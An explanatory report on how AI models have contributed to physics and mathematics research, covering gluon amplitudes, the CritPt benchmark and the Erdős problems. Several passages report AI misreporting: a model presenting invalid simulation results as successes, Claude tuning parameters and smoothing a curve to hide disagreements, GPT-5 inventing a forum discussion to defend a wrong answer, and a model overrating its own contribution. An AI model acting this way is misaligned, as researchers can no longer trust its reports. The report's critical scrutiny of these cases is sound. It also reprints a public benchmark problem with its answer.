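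The easier question was a substantial hint, because the two equations are the same in different coordinates. The flat equation uses the distance ρ from an axis and the height z along it. The black-hole equation uses a radius r and x, the cosine of an angle, along with the black hole's mass M and a rotation parameter a. Setting z = (r − M)x and ρ² = (r² − 2Mr + a²)(1 − x²) turns the black-hole equation into exactly the flat one. The flat symmetries then carry over and only need to be rewritten in terms of r and x. Lupsasca suggests that the model may have used a change of coordinates like this. If so, it still had to find the connection itself.

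The published paper might also have helped. It came out in June 2025, two months before GPT-5, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?*, so a model with web search could have found it. Lupsasca writes that the model did not have access to the paper. The failed first attempt supports him, because a model that had read the paper would probably not have denied that the symmetries exist. But the successful attempt was a separate conversation. In another of the case studies, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says he read the model's reasoning to make sure it had not searched the web. Lupsasca does not mention doing this, though he published the conversation.

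Later accounts of the test omit details or get them wrong. OpenAI Academy's *How Alex Lupsasca learned to trust AI for real physics* (2026) says the model needed only "minimal guidance" and leaves out the failed attempt and the easier question. The Harvard Gazette names the model as ChatGPT-5.2 pro, which did not exist in August 2025. The test persuaded Lupsasca to contact OpenAI, which hired him in October 2025.

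### Help with new calculations

Two other physicists in the collection used GPT-5 Pro on problems whose answers they did not have.

Brian Spears of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory studies fusion in imploding capsules of hydrogen fuel. A hot spot in the middle ignites first, and the burn must then spread into the colder, denser fuel around it. Spears wanted to know what change in density between the hot spot and the surrounding fuel would help the burn spread. GPT-5 Pro wrote an equation for the temperature of a motionless ball of fuel, with terms for heat conduction, heating by the particles that fusion produces, and energy lost as radiation. It also wrote the simulation in minutes. Spears thinks that would have taken him a few working days.

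Spears had to do more of the work in choosing the settings. The simulation blew up if the hot spot was too strong, and no burn started if it was too weak. He spent a few hours looking for useful settings in between, with little help from the model, which sometimes presented empty or invalid results as successes. Spears and the model then mapped how fast the burn travels for different density profiles, and the best profiles gave about 100 kilometres per second. The simulation deliberately leaves out the implosion, so the map is a guide to what to try in a fuller simulation, not yet a finding about real capsules.

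Robert Scherrer, a colleague of Lupsasca's at Vanderbilt, was studying gravitational waves from cosmic strings, hypothetical thin threads of energy that may have formed in the early universe. Loops of cosmic string would emit these waves at whole-number multiples n of a base frequency. Other physicists had argued that the power falls as 1/n² for large n, but Scherrer and his student David Storm got a different result numerically. After about six months of work, Scherrer confirmed their result with a formula for square loops and even n, which showed the power falling more slowly, as (ln n)/n².

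He asked GPT-5 Pro to evaluate the integral for odd n. He stopped the first attempt after several hours without an answer. He then tried again, adding that his paper with Storm contained a solution for even n, and 40 minutes later the model gave this result for the integral:

4π[ln(nπ) + γ − Ci(nπ)]

Here γ is about 0.577, and Ci is a standard function that shrinks towards zero as n grows. For large n the result is the same as Scherrer's for even n, as he had expected from his numerical work. He had not known the Ci term, which matters for small n. The model expanded the integral in two standard families of functions, whereas Scherrer had split it into three pieces and handled each separately.

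Scherrer chose the special case and wrote out the integral, and the model did the derivation. He writes that he would have included the result in his earlier paper if he had known it then. The problem remained unsolved for loops of other shapes, and he thinks solving it for those would justify a new paper.

### An exact solution for a chain of spins

Weiguo Yin of Brookhaven National Laboratory had used an older OpenAI model on a new problem months earlier. In *Exact Solution of the Frustrated Potts Model with Next-Nearest-Neighbor Interactions*, Yin (2025) studies a row of sites that can each be in one of q states, or colours. The energy falls by J₁ for each pair of neighbours with the same colour, and by J₂ for each pair of sites two places apart with the same colour. If J₂ is negative, the two interactions can favour incompatible arrangements of colours. Physicists solved the two-colour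 case, the Ising model, long ago, but had no exact solution for more colours.

The standard method uses a transfer matrix, which describes how the colours of one pair of neighbours affect those of the next pair. Its largest eigenvalue determines the energy, entropy and other properties of a very long chain. With q colours, the matrix has q² rows and columns, so it is 9×9 for three colours and 10,000×10,000 for a hundred.

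Yin took OpenAI's o3-mini-high through the three-colour case one prompt at a time. The model made quite a few mistakes, but the work led to a way to reduce the 9×9 matrix to 2×2 by symmetry. The model got no further and warned that the number of ways to rearrange the colours grows quickly with the number of colours, q.

Yin noticed that the cases with two and three colours both ended in a 2×2 matrix, and he worked out why. Swapping colours does not change the energy. For the largest eigenvalue, all that matters about two neighbours is therefore whether their colours match, and this leaves two possibilities however many colours there are. For any q, the matrix is

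```
e^(β(J₁ + J₂))         √(q−1) e^(βJ₁/2)
√(q−1) e^(βJ₁/2)       e^(βJ₂) + q − 2
```

where β is 1 divided by the temperature in suitable units. The formula is easy to test. If J₂ is 0, the larger eigenvalue is e^(βJ₁) + q − 1, the textbook answer for a chain in which only neighbours interact. For three colours, a computer can compare the result with the full 9×9 matrix.

The model helped to solve one case, and Yin found the general solution. Earlier researchers had already reduced the problem to a small matrix that they could solve numerically, so the advance was the exact formula. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Physicist Teams with AI to Solve a Decades-old Physics Maze* reports that Physical Review B published the paper. Yin used the same model to study related chains in *Half-ice, half-fire driven ultranarrow phase crossover in 1D decorated q-state Potts ferrimagnets*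 (Yin, 2025). The subtitle calls that work an "AI-co-led exploration", which implies a larger role for the AI.

### Why physicists expected zero

In February 2026 a model proposed a general formula that physicists had been unable to find. The formula gives a scattering amplitude, a number physicists use to calculate the probability that colliding particles will produce a particular set of outgoing particles. Physicists usually calculate the amplitude by adding up Feynman diagrams, each of which represents one way the particles can interact. The simplest diagrams, called tree diagrams, have no closed loops.

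The particles here are gluons, which carry the strong nuclear force. A gluon has plus or minus helicity, depending on whether its spin points along its direction of motion or against it. In 1986 Parke and Taylor found a one-line formula for tree amplitudes with two minus gluons and any number of plus gluons. Textbooks give the amplitude as zero when more than three gluons take part and only one is minus.

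The usual argument that tree amplitudes with a single minus gluon are zero relies on counting vectors. Each of the n gluons has a polarisation vector, which describes its helicity. To calculate the amplitude, physicists multiply vectors together in pairs until only a number is left. With a single minus gluon, they can choose the polarisation vectors so that the product of any two is zero. Each polarisation vector then has to pair with a momentum. The momenta come from the points in the diagram where gluons meet, and a tree diagram supplies at most n − 2 momenta. That is too few for n polarisation vectors, so every diagram gives zero.

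Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues describe an exception in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026). The momentum of a massless particle can be split into two pairs of numbers, λ and λ̃. Making all the products zero involves dividing by a quantity that is zero if the minus gluon's λ is proportional to another gluon's. The polarisation vectors then become infinite and the argument fails. The amplitude is nonzero when the λs of all the gluons are proportional to one another but the λ̃s are not, an arrangement the physicists call half-collinear.

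A configuration in which the λs line up but the λ̃s do not requires either complex momenta or Klein space, a mathematical spacetime with two dimensions of time and two of space. No particle collider could produce it, because in ordinary spacetime λ determines the direction of λ̃.

Before they used a language model, Alfredo Guevara, David Skinner and Andrew Strominger already thought the amplitudes might not vanish, and Guevara had worked out a very complicated expression for them, according to the Harvard Gazette. They tried to simplify it with an earlier version of ChatGPT in spring 2025, but it "just fumbled", Strominger said. Lupsasca, a former student of Strominger's, later invited him to try again at OpenAI.

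### From 32 terms to one product

If one removes the factors that all these amplitudes share, the rest depends only on the λ̃s. In Klein space each λ̃ is an arrow in a plane, and with a suitable choice of scale the arrows add up to zero. Let sg₁₂ be +1 if the shorter turn from arrow 1 to arrow 2 is clockwise, and −1 if it is anticlockwise. The amplitudes for three and four gluons are then

A₁₂₃ = sg₁₂

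A₁₂₃₄ = ½(sg₂₃ sg₄₁ + sg₁₂ sg₃₄)

The physicists worked out the cases up to six gluons by hand. The expression for five has eight terms, and the one for six has 32.

GPT-5.2 Pro found much shorter forms of all four expressions for the case in which gluon 1 comes in and decays into the others. In the plane, this means that a straight line through the origin separates arrow 1 from all the other arrows. For four gluons, the sum becomes a product:

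A₁₂₃₄ = ¼(sg₁₂ + sg₂₃)(sg₃₄ + sg₄₁)

Suppose gluons 2, 3 and 4 have the arrows (1, 0), (1, 5) and (1, 1). The arrows must add up to zero, so gluon 1 has the arrow (−3, −6). The signs sg₁₂ and sg₂₃ are −1, and sg₃₄ and sg₄₁ are +1. The original expression gives ½(−1 − 1) = −1, and the product gives ¼ × (−2) × 2 = −1.

From these four cases, the model guessed a formula for a decay involving any number of gluons:

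A₁…ₙ = (1/2ⁿ⁻²) × the product, for m = 2 to n − 1, of (sg₍m,m+1₎ + sg₍1,2…m₎)

The second sign in each bracket compares arrow 1 with the sum of arrows 2 to m. Every bracket equals −2, 0 or 2, so the amplitude is always −1, 0 or 1. For six gluons, the formula has four brackets instead of 32 terms.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) reports that an internal, scaffolded version of GPT-5.2 then spent about 12 hours on the problem, arrived at the same formula and proved it.

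The proof uses a version of the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method that builds amplitudes for many gluons out of simpler pieces. The recursion splits the list of gluons into consecutive groups in every possible way and adds up the results. For a decay, an argument about weighted averages shows that any group of two or more outgoing gluons contributes zero, so only the split into single gluons is left. This split gives a product in which each factor depends on two signs, and equals their shared sign if they agree and zero if they differ. Each factor can therefore be written as half the sum of the two signs, which leads to the model's formula.

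OpenAI did not release the transcripts, so outsiders cannot tell how much the physicists guided the models. The best outside assessment is *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*, by jakubkrys, a blogger with a doctorate in gluon amplitudes. The blogger credits people with finding the exception, and credits both people and GPT-5.2 Pro with the simplification, including the choice to look at decays. The proof was probably mostly the model's work, and the blogger could not have found it without guidance. In a small test, Claude Opus 4.6 also found the flaw in the textbook argument, but only after a hint.

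### How independent was the checking?

Two of the paper's five authors, Lupsasca and vice president Kevin Weil, work at OpenAI. The other three work at universities or research institutes, but Strominger was a guest at OpenAI when the team completed the paper. By August 2026 he also listed OpenAI as an affiliation.

The team spent a week checking the solution by hand and writing it up. They confirmed that the formula satisfies the recursion and obeys Weinberg's soft theorem. Under this theorem, as the energy of one gluon approaches zero, the amplitude must become the amplitude without that gluon, multiplied by a known factor. For gluon n, the factor is ½(sg₍n−1,n₎ + sg₍n,1₎). Because the arrows add up to zero, this equals the last bracket of the formula multiplied by one of the formula's factors of ½. The formula also satisfies three other standard identities for gluon amplitudes.

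No independent group carried out these checks, but the paper contains the recursion and a sketch of the proof. Anyone with the right training can follow the argument or compare the formula with the recursion for randomly chosen arrows. The authors' ties to OpenAI therefore matter less to the formula's correctness than to the reliability of their account of who did what.

OpenAI's announcement includes praise from two other physicists, Nima Arkani-Hamed and Nathaniel Craig. Craig calls the paper "clearly journal-level research". Neither says that he checked the proof, and Arkani-Hamed was not a complete outsider, since the authors thank him for discussions.

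GPT-5.2 Pro came up with the formula, and Strominger said that the physicists might never have found it. But people chose the question, found the exception and calculated the cases from which the model generalised. Lupsasca therefore gave the models too much credit when telling the Harvard Gazette that this was the first significant discovery in theoretical physics "done by an AI".

### From gluons to gravitons

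In March 2026 the same five authors published a similar result for gravitons, the hypothetical particles that carry gravity. This time they released a transcript. They gave GPT-5.2 Pro the text of the gluon paper and asked it to extend the work to gravity, with two warnings about differences between the theories. As jakubkrys shows, many of the later prompts were only a few words long, such as "go ahead".

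Some of the prompts contained ideas for solving the problem. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) credits GPT-5.2 Pro with a "surprising technique", a theorem that simplifies sums over branching networks. One prompt includes an instruction to use this theorem, but the prompts alone do not show whether the model had suggested it first. Another prompt includes a question about whether the result gets simpler in some special case, and a suggestion to put the particles in a particular order. The case the model then found involves such an order, along with the condition that one outgoing particle is an outlier.

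Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero*, give the results. For five gravitons, the general expression has 44 terms. In the special case it shrinks to

([21] + [31] + [41]) × ([32] + [42]) × [43]

where the size of [21] is the area of the parallelogram formed by arrows 2 and 1. Unlike the gluon amplitudes, which jump between −1, 0 and 1, these vary with the momenta.

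The transcript dates from 17 February, five days after the gluon paper appeared, and the graviton paper followed on 4 March. OpenAI says that checking and writing up the derivations took much of that time. The transcript does not cover all of the AI's work, because the paper also credits an unreleased OpenAI model with a significant role "at all stages" and does not say what that model did.

### Who has used the result?

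The amplitudes may help with a puzzle about self-dual Yang–Mills theory, a simplified version of the theory of gluons. The simplified theory's classical equations have a wide variety of solutions. Its tree amplitudes should contain the same information, but physicists had thought that almost all of them were zero. Guevara and colleagues suggest that the new amplitudes supply the missing information, but say the amplitudes' role in the full theory of gluons is still unclear. Strominger expects the findings to interest specialists in one subfield.

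Four physicists at Queen Mary University of London, none of whom worked on the gluon paper, have extended its results. In *N=4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry*, Brandhuber, Pichini and colleagues (2026) extend the amplitudes to an idealised theory in which extra symmetries relate gluons to other particles, and show that one of the theory's hidden symmetries still holds for the new amplitudes. They did most of the calculations with Claude Opus 4.6 and confirmed all of them themselves. Their work is good evidence that the result matters to other specialists, but weaker evidence that the general formula is right, because they took the gluon amplitudes from the original paper. For three particles, their version does agree with a previously known result.

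They also explain why an amplitude that vanishes in ordinary spacetime can be useful. Three-gluon amplitudes vanish there too, but physicists use them as building blocks to calculate larger amplitudes that do not vanish.

In *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS4*, Heuveline, Ruzziconi and colleagues (2026) derive the known amplitudes for three and four gluons by a different method. They start with a curved spacetime that has a boundary, calculate quantities on the boundary, and then let the curvature go to zero. This is a useful check on those two cases, but people had already worked them out by hand, so it does not test the model's general formula, which covers any number of gluons. Strominger also co-wrote this paper.

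The result also appears in *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (Miller, 2026), a long set of review notes. The main text still says that the amplitudes vanish for more than three particles, but Miller corrects this in a footnote that cites the recent work. He accepts the result without rederiving it. He and Guevara both work at the Institute for Advanced Study and are writing a paper together.

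### A theorem from a longer collaboration

In September 2026 Yin used ChatGPT 5.6 to study his chain of colours again. His 2025 formula applies only to very long chains, but *A Human–AI Theorem Connecting Spontaneous and Field-Induced Mechanisms of Collective Behavior* (Yin, 2026) gives an exact solution for open chains of any length.

The solution depends on a substitution that ChatGPT found. It numbers the colours from 0 to q − 1 and replaces each colour with that colour minus the next one, counting in a circle so that q is the same as 0. It then reverses the sign of every other difference. Two neighbours match if the new number between them is 0, and two sites two places apart match if the two new numbers between them are equal. With three colours, for example, the chain 0, 1, 0 has the differences 2 and 1, and reversing the first gives 1 and 1, which are equal because the outer colours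 match. J₁ now acts on single numbers, as a magnetic field would, and J₂ acts on pairs of neighbouring numbers. Physicists had solved this simpler chain in 1994.

The substitution takes only a few lines to check, but as far as Yin knows, nobody had published it. He thinks physicists missed it because they usually treat the colours as labels, which cannot be subtracted from one another.

The collaboration also produced a theorem about chains of arrows that can point in any number of dimensions. In 1990 Harada and Mikeska had argued that no substitution of this kind could be derived for arrows in three dimensions, because the result of two rotations depends on their order. ChatGPT's proof describes each arrow relative to the one before it, using a reflection instead of a rotation at each step to line up the axes. The proof works whatever the order because a reflection undoes itself.

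Yin documents the work in a 154-page transcript. He had planned to study only very long chains with the standard interactions. ChatGPT suggested, unprompted, that the result would hold for any form of interaction between the arrows, and tested this numerically. Yin then gave it a broader claim, covering chains of any length and arrows in any number of dimensions, and it found the proof. He later noticed that the same proof works even if the interactions differ from site to site.

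Yin rates the model's contributions on his own nine-level scale and puts two episodes at the top level. One is the proof of the broader claim. His prompt included that claim, but he rates the episode at the top level because the idea of allowing any interaction had come from the model. ChatGPT rated its own contribution to an earlier part of the work at level 8, but it was level 4 by Yin's definitions.

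## How often are models wrong in physics, and who notices?

Physicists seldom publish their unsuccessful conversations with models, so the published successes are a poor guide to how often models fail. Benchmarks are better because they count every wrong answer.

One of the hardest physics benchmarks is CritPt. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 71 problems from most fields of modern physics. More than 50 physicists wrote the problems, drawing on their own research. They consider a typical problem about as hard as a warm-up project for a new graduate student.

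### How CritPt works

Some problems are variations on published results, while others apply a known method to a new system or fill in a step that a paper left out. The physicists avoided answers that a model could find online or guess. Many physics calculations end in 0, ½ or π even if the reasoning is wrong, so most CritPt answers are long formulas or numbers with several decimal places. Each problem took more than 40 hours of expert work on average and usually went through at least three rounds of revision.

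The model writes out its solution freely, then puts the final answer into a template of Python code. A program compares this answer, but not the reasoning, with the expert's. It accepts numbers within a range the expert chose, uses algebra software to test whether two formulas are equivalent, and runs any functions on test cases. If an answer has several parts, all must be right.

Zhu and colleagues published the solution to one problem and keep the other 70 solutions private. Developers can submit answers to an online server, but only for all 70 problems at once, and the server returns only the overall score. This makes it hard to discover the answers by trial and error.

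CritPt's answer formats draw partly on TPBench, a benchmark from earlier in 2025 with 57 problems in high-energy theory and cosmology. The problems range from undergraduate to research level, and the models of the time failed most of the research-level ones.

### A sample problem

The public CritPt problem concerns errors in a quantum computer, whose basic units are called qubits. A code stores two qubits of information in four physical qubits, which makes some errors detectable. The computer prepares the four qubits using two-qubit gates. Each gate fails with probability p and then causes one of 15 equally likely errors. The user discards every run in which the code detects an error. The task is to find how closely the state produced in the remaining runs matches the intended state.

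Two smaller questions lead up to this one, and both use a simpler circuit in which two gates each link a separate pair of qubits. Three of the 15 errors leave a linked pair unchanged, so each gate damages its pair with probability 12p/15. The probability that neither does is (1 − 12p/15)², so if p is 1%, about 1.6% of runs are damaged.

Some runs are still wrong after the user discards those with detected errors. The code detects any harmful error from a single gate, so an error goes undetected only if both gates fail in matching ways. The 12 harmful errors a gate can make fall into three groups of four, and the errors within each group have the same effect, so the probability of a match is 3 × (4p/15)², or 16p²/75. The user keeps a run with probability 1 − 8p/5 + 64p²/75. The share of kept runs that are wrong is the first probability divided by the second, which is about 1 in 46,000 if p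 is 1%.

The full problem has five gates and an extra qubit that helps to detect errors. Each gate can work or fail in 15 ways, so there are 16⁵ combinations, or about a million. The correct answer for the share of kept runs that are wrong is

```
 16/25 p² − 128/125 p³ + 2048/3375 p⁴ − 32768/253125 p⁵
─────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
 1 − 68/15 p + 704/75 p² − 32768/3375 p³
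   + 253952/50625 p⁴ − 262144/253125 p⁵
```

For p = 1%, this is about 1 in 15,000. If a model miscounted and wrote 17/25 instead of 16/25, its formula would still give an error rate of zero at p = 0 and a slightly higher rate as p grew. A reader could not spot the mistake by looking at the formula, but could find it by running a program that goes through the million combinations.

### Scores

| Model | Extra help | CritPt score |
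|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 | Running code | 10.6% |
| GPT-5 | Running code and web search | 12.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | None | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | None | 30.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Scaffold with several agents | 31.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | None | 35.7% |

Zhu and colleagues averaged the GPT-5 scores over five attempts at each problem. No other model they tested scored above 2%. Even GPT-5 was unreliable. Without tools, it consistently solved only three of the 70 problems.

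The researchers also tested the models on the smaller questions, which they call checkpoints. GPT-5 without tools got 15.3% of these right when it had to build on its own earlier answers, and 20% when they gave it the correct answer to each previous question. Mistakes carried forward therefore explain only a small part of the failures.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has since run newer models on the same problems. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 9.1%, which The Decoder reported as a sobering result. Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* lists Claude Fable 5.2's 35.7% as the top score in late 2026. That is more than six times GPT-5's score without tools, but the model still got nearly two-thirds of its answers wrong.

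Models can catch some of these mistakes themselves. Hugging Face's *physics-intern* describes a scaffold in which agents with different roles work on a problem and other agents criticise each stage. It raised the score of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, from 8% to 21.4%. Some of the gain may come from using more compute on each problem, and the system still failed on most problems.

### Mistakes in the benchmark

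Some of the errors were in CritPt itself. Its creators and other physicists have reviewed the problems and released a second version that corrects mistakes, typos and questions that left out necessary information. The original problems had these faults despite more than 40 hours of expert work on each and several rounds of review. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the creators also improved the grading software in November 2026, and the company then regraded every model's answers to the new version.

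The original scores may therefore understate what the models can do. When the second version came out, seven frontier models solved 30 of its 70 problems in all five attempts, so each must have scored at least 43%, more than the best score on the original. The corrections may not explain the whole difference, because models can run code on the new version but could not in the company's tests of the original.

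Artificial Analysis now leaves those 30 problems out of its overall model ranking because they no longer distinguish the best models from one another. The other 40 better show what models still get wrong, but the company chose them for being hard, so scores on them don't measure how often models are wrong in physics generally.

### Mistakes that experts caught

A program can check answers on a benchmark, but in research a physicist usually has to catch the mistakes. GPT-5 Pro wrongly answered that Lupsasca's black-hole equation had only trivial symmetries. He recognized the error because he had already found the nontrivial ones. A physicist without that knowledge might have accepted the answer and stopped looking. Bubeck and colleagues warn that GPT-5 can "confidently make mistakes" and "ardently defend them", and that small changes in a prompt can change the result.

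Matthew Schwartz, a particle physicist at Harvard, described in 2026 how he supervised Claude through a calculation about the pattern of particles that fly out of electron–positron collisions. He treated the model like a graduate student and checked its work repeatedly. Claude adjusted parameters to make its plots agree instead of finding out why they disagreed. When it estimated the uncertainty in its results, it left out a contribution on the grounds that it was too large, and smoothed a curve to make it look better. A central formula was also wrong because Claude had carried it over from a different physical problem.

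The first two kinds of error are especially hard to notice because they remove the evidence that something is wrong. A physicist who saw two curves disagree would look for a mistake, but agreement looks like a successful check.

### A disputed paper

Peer review can also catch mistakes. In 2025 Steve Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, published a paper in Physics Letters B and credited its main idea to GPT-5. The paper is about proposals to add nonlinear terms to quantum mechanics, which would make the law governing a quantum state depend on the state itself.

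Under relativity, observers can disagree about which of two distant events happened first, so a theory must give the same result whichever of two distant regions a physicist updates first. In ordinary quantum theory, this holds if the energy terms for the two regions commute, meaning that their order doesn't matter. Nonlinear terms add further conditions, because updating one region changes the state, which may change the law that applies in the other. Hsu derived these conditions and concluded that nonlinear terms violate them.

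Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, publicly criticised the paper, although it had passed peer review. Referees judge whether an argument is sound and interesting, but rarely have time to rederive everything. A derivation like this one can also have correct algebra and still rest on a condition that does not answer the physical question. Journal acceptance is therefore only moderate evidence that such a result is right.

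### A wrong formula and its repair

In October 2026 an AI system's wrong answer led to a correct result. *Gluons and Knots* (Guevara, 2026) returned to the gluon amplitudes that Guevara and his colleagues had studied in February. GPT-5.2 Pro's short formula covered only decays, and other cases still required a sum whose number of terms grows exponentially with the number of gluons. Guevara wanted a simpler description of every case.

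The gluons' arrows add up to zero, so they form a closed polygon when drawn end to end, though it may cross itself. The amplitude is a whole number. As the polygon gradually changes shape, the amplitude can change only when the polygon passes through certain special shapes, such as one in which a corner touches another edge. These special shapes divide the polygons into classes, five for four gluons and 3,424 for seven, if one ignores which gluon comes first.

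The new formula turns the polygon into a knot by setting which line passes over the other at each crossing. It then cuts the polygon at its crossings into smaller loops, in every way that certain rules allow. Each loop contributes one coefficient from its HOMFLY-PT polynomial, an expression that mathematicians use to tell knots apart. For each way of cutting, the formula multiplies the loops' coefficients together, and it then adds up these products, some with a minus sign.

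A five-pointed star is a simple example because the only permitted choice is to leave it uncut. It becomes a standard knot with five crossings, and the required coefficient is −2. If the star is drawn anticlockwise, it has five left turns. An odd number of left turns reverses the sign, so the amplitude is 2, which agrees with the older sum. For a seven-pointed star, the amplitude is −5.

The basic form of this formula came from Black-Box-Arena, an automated system that uses AI to look for new formulas in physics and mathematics. Guevara writes in his acknowledgments that the system's formula was incorrect and that he "managed to patch several details". He also supplied the physical interpretation. The system contributed a valuable idea, but its formula would have earned no credit on a benchmark that graded only final answers.

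Guevara's argument for the corrected formula starts with rules for how the amplitude jumps when the polygon passes through a special shape. He shows that these rules, together with the behaviour of very low-energy gluons and the value for a triangle, determine the amplitude of every polygon. He then only needs to show that the knot formula obeys the same rules. A companion proof in Lean sets out the assumptions. The main text does not prove one case, in which three edges pass through the same point in a particular arrangement. Guevara tested this case by computer for up to nine gluons and found no exception.

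After he finished the first version, GPT-6 Astra found another proof. The proof defines a new quantity for each polygon by adding and subtracting the products of amplitudes for every way of cutting the polygon. This quantity is zero for any polygon that turns both left and right. For a polygon that turns only one way, it equals the knot coefficient, apart from a possible change of sign. Reversing the additions and subtractions then gives the knot formula.

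The new proof starts from the standard recursion for gluon amplitudes instead of the rules for jumps, so it offers a way to avoid the case that Guevara had tested but not proved. It also has a Lean version. Two different arguments and extensive numerical tests now support the formula, which is stronger evidence than most AI-assisted results in physics have.

Guevara also suggests in the paper that the knot formula describes a quantity in string theory. He calls this connection conjectural, and these checks do not cover it.

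### Why physics is harder to check than mathematics or code

The knot formula was unusually easy to test because it gives whole numbers, which could be compared with the results of an existing, slower formula. A physicist who calculates something for the first time usually has no correct answer to compare it with, whereas a programmer can run a program against its tests and a mathematician can sometimes have a proof checked in Lean. CritPt can grade answers automatically only because experts had already solved its problems.

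Physicists also rely on approximations, which can be wrong without leading to a contradiction. The textbook formula for the period of a pendulum assumes that it swings through a small angle. If a model uses it for a pendulum released from 90°, the units and algebra are right, and the formula still works for small swings, but the real period is about 18% longer. Lean could confirm that the formula follows from the simplified equation, but not that the simplified equation describes this pendulum. An experiment would reveal the error, but experiments cannot yet test many of the theories that physicists study with these models.

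Physicists can look for mistakes by checking units, special cases and conservation laws, but a wrong formula can pass all of these tests. Finding the remaining errors often takes someone who knows the calculation well, and for a specialised problem there may be few such people. Even Guevara, an expert on these amplitudes, needed knowledge from another field for his knot formula, and he thanks the mathematician Lenhard Ng for comments on an earlier version. Experts are still needed when a second language model is the judge, because such judges can be unreliable, especially on material beyond their ability. Zhu and colleagues decided against using one for CritPt for this reason.

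## Did models solve open mathematical problems, or find answers already in print?

Specialists can usually tell whether a mathematical proof is correct by reading it carefully. It can be harder to tell whether the result is new, because an earlier solution may be decades old, written in another language or expressed in another field's terminology. In October 2025, OpenAI staff publicly mistook old solutions for new ones.

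### Ten Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists problems posed by Paul Erdős. At the end of October 2025 it had 1,105 problems, and Bloom had marked 685 as open. Mark Sellke of OpenAI and Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University asked GPT-5 to search the internet for a solution to each open problem, and it found solutions to ten.

Sellke announced this accurately, describing the problems as "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called Weil's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", as Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*. On Bloom's site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem,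 and GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil deleted the post, and colleagues who had repeated the claim apologised.

Bloom added that the literature search was impressive enough without exaggeration. The examples Bubeck and colleagues give in OpenAI's collection of GPT-5 case studies support his view. One solution was in a side remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and even a published review of the paper had missed it. Most of the argument was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated so that Sawhney and Sellke could check it. Another solution followed from a more general theorem in a paper that never mentions Erdős or his problem, so a search for the problem's wording would probably have missed it.

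In one case, GPT-5 added an easy step to a published result, which an ordinary search engine could not have done. Erdős had asked about a kind of infinite network in which any m points include nearly m/2 with no links among them. GPT-5 found a paper on networks in which any m points include nearly m that split into two groups, with no links inside either group. It added the step that the larger group contains at least half of those points, which gives what Erdős wanted.

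Failed searches were also useful. Bloom, Terence Tao and others began noting on the site when GPT-5 and other models could not find a solution, because such a failure is some evidence that a problem really is open.

### A published proof without its source

A model can also present a published argument without naming its source. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5, in effect, how few networks can be drawn on the same n points so that every group of two or more points has an odd number of links among its points in at least one network. For three points, one triangle is enough, because any two points have one link between them and all three have three.

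GPT-5 first defended the answer n with faulty arguments and a made-up discussion on a question-and-answer website. When the researchers challenged it, it gave an elegant and correct proof that at least n/2 networks, rounded down, are necessary. Guruswami and Gopalan then showed that this number is enough. They later learned that Noga Alon had published the same answer almost three years earlier, with the same proof GPT-5 had given. A new query to GPT-5 Pro then turned up Alon's paper.

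Another experiment is better evidence that GPT-5 could do more than recall proofs. Gradient descent looks for the lowest point of a function by taking repeated steps downhill. The first version of a 2025 paper examined how large the steps can be if no step may lower the function's value by more than the step before it. It contained proofs that step sizes up to 1/L always meet this condition, where L is the limit on how fast the slope can change, and that sizes above 1.75/L can violate it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave GPT-5 Pro this version, and in under 18 minutes it proved that step sizes up to 1.5/L always meet the condition.

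A revised version of the paper had already reached 1.75/L, so this result was not new. But GPT-5 Pro's proof was quite different from the revision's, and Bubeck found no sign of a web search in the model's reasoning. He thinks most experts would have needed a few days to find the proof.

### A problem that really was open

Bubeck and colleagues present four results as new. Three are about online algorithms, patterns in trees and dynamic networks, one each. The fourth solves Erdős problem 848, which is about sets of whole numbers between 1 and N. For any a and b in the set, including a = b, ab + 1 must be divisible by the square of a prime. The numbers 7, 32, 57 and so on, which leave a remainder of 7 when divided by 25, form such a set because ab + 1 is always a multiple of 25. For example, 7 × 32 + 1 is 225, or 9 × 25. The theorem is that for every sufficiently large N, no such set has more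 members than this one.

That set contains 4% of the numbers up to N, so the task is to show that no other set can contain more. Wouter van Doorn had already posted a first step toward this on Bloom's website. Because a and b can be equal, a² + 1 must be divisible by the square of a prime, which is true of only about 10.5% of numbers.

Sawhney then asked GPT-5 Pro for a sharper argument, using a prompt based on a comment by Stijn Cambie. After 21 minutes the model proposed using one member of the set, b, whose remainder when divided by 25 is neither 7 nor 18, to restrict all the others. (The numbers with remainder 18 form a set that works in the same way as those with remainder 7.) If another member, a, has remainder 7 or 18, then ab + 1 cannot be a multiple of 25, so it must be divisible by the square of some other prime, which is much rarer. This lowers the limit from 10.5% to about 5.5%.

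GPT-5 Pro made numerous errors when it tried to go further, and Sawhney turned the idea into a complete proof. The next step uses the fact that if b is even, ab + 1 is odd and cannot be divisible by 4. This lowers the limit to about 3.8%, so a set with 4% of the numbers cannot contain an even b of this kind. Similar arguments rule out the odd ones. Sawhney and Sellke describe GPT-5's contribution as a key step "sandwiched between two layers of human mathematics".

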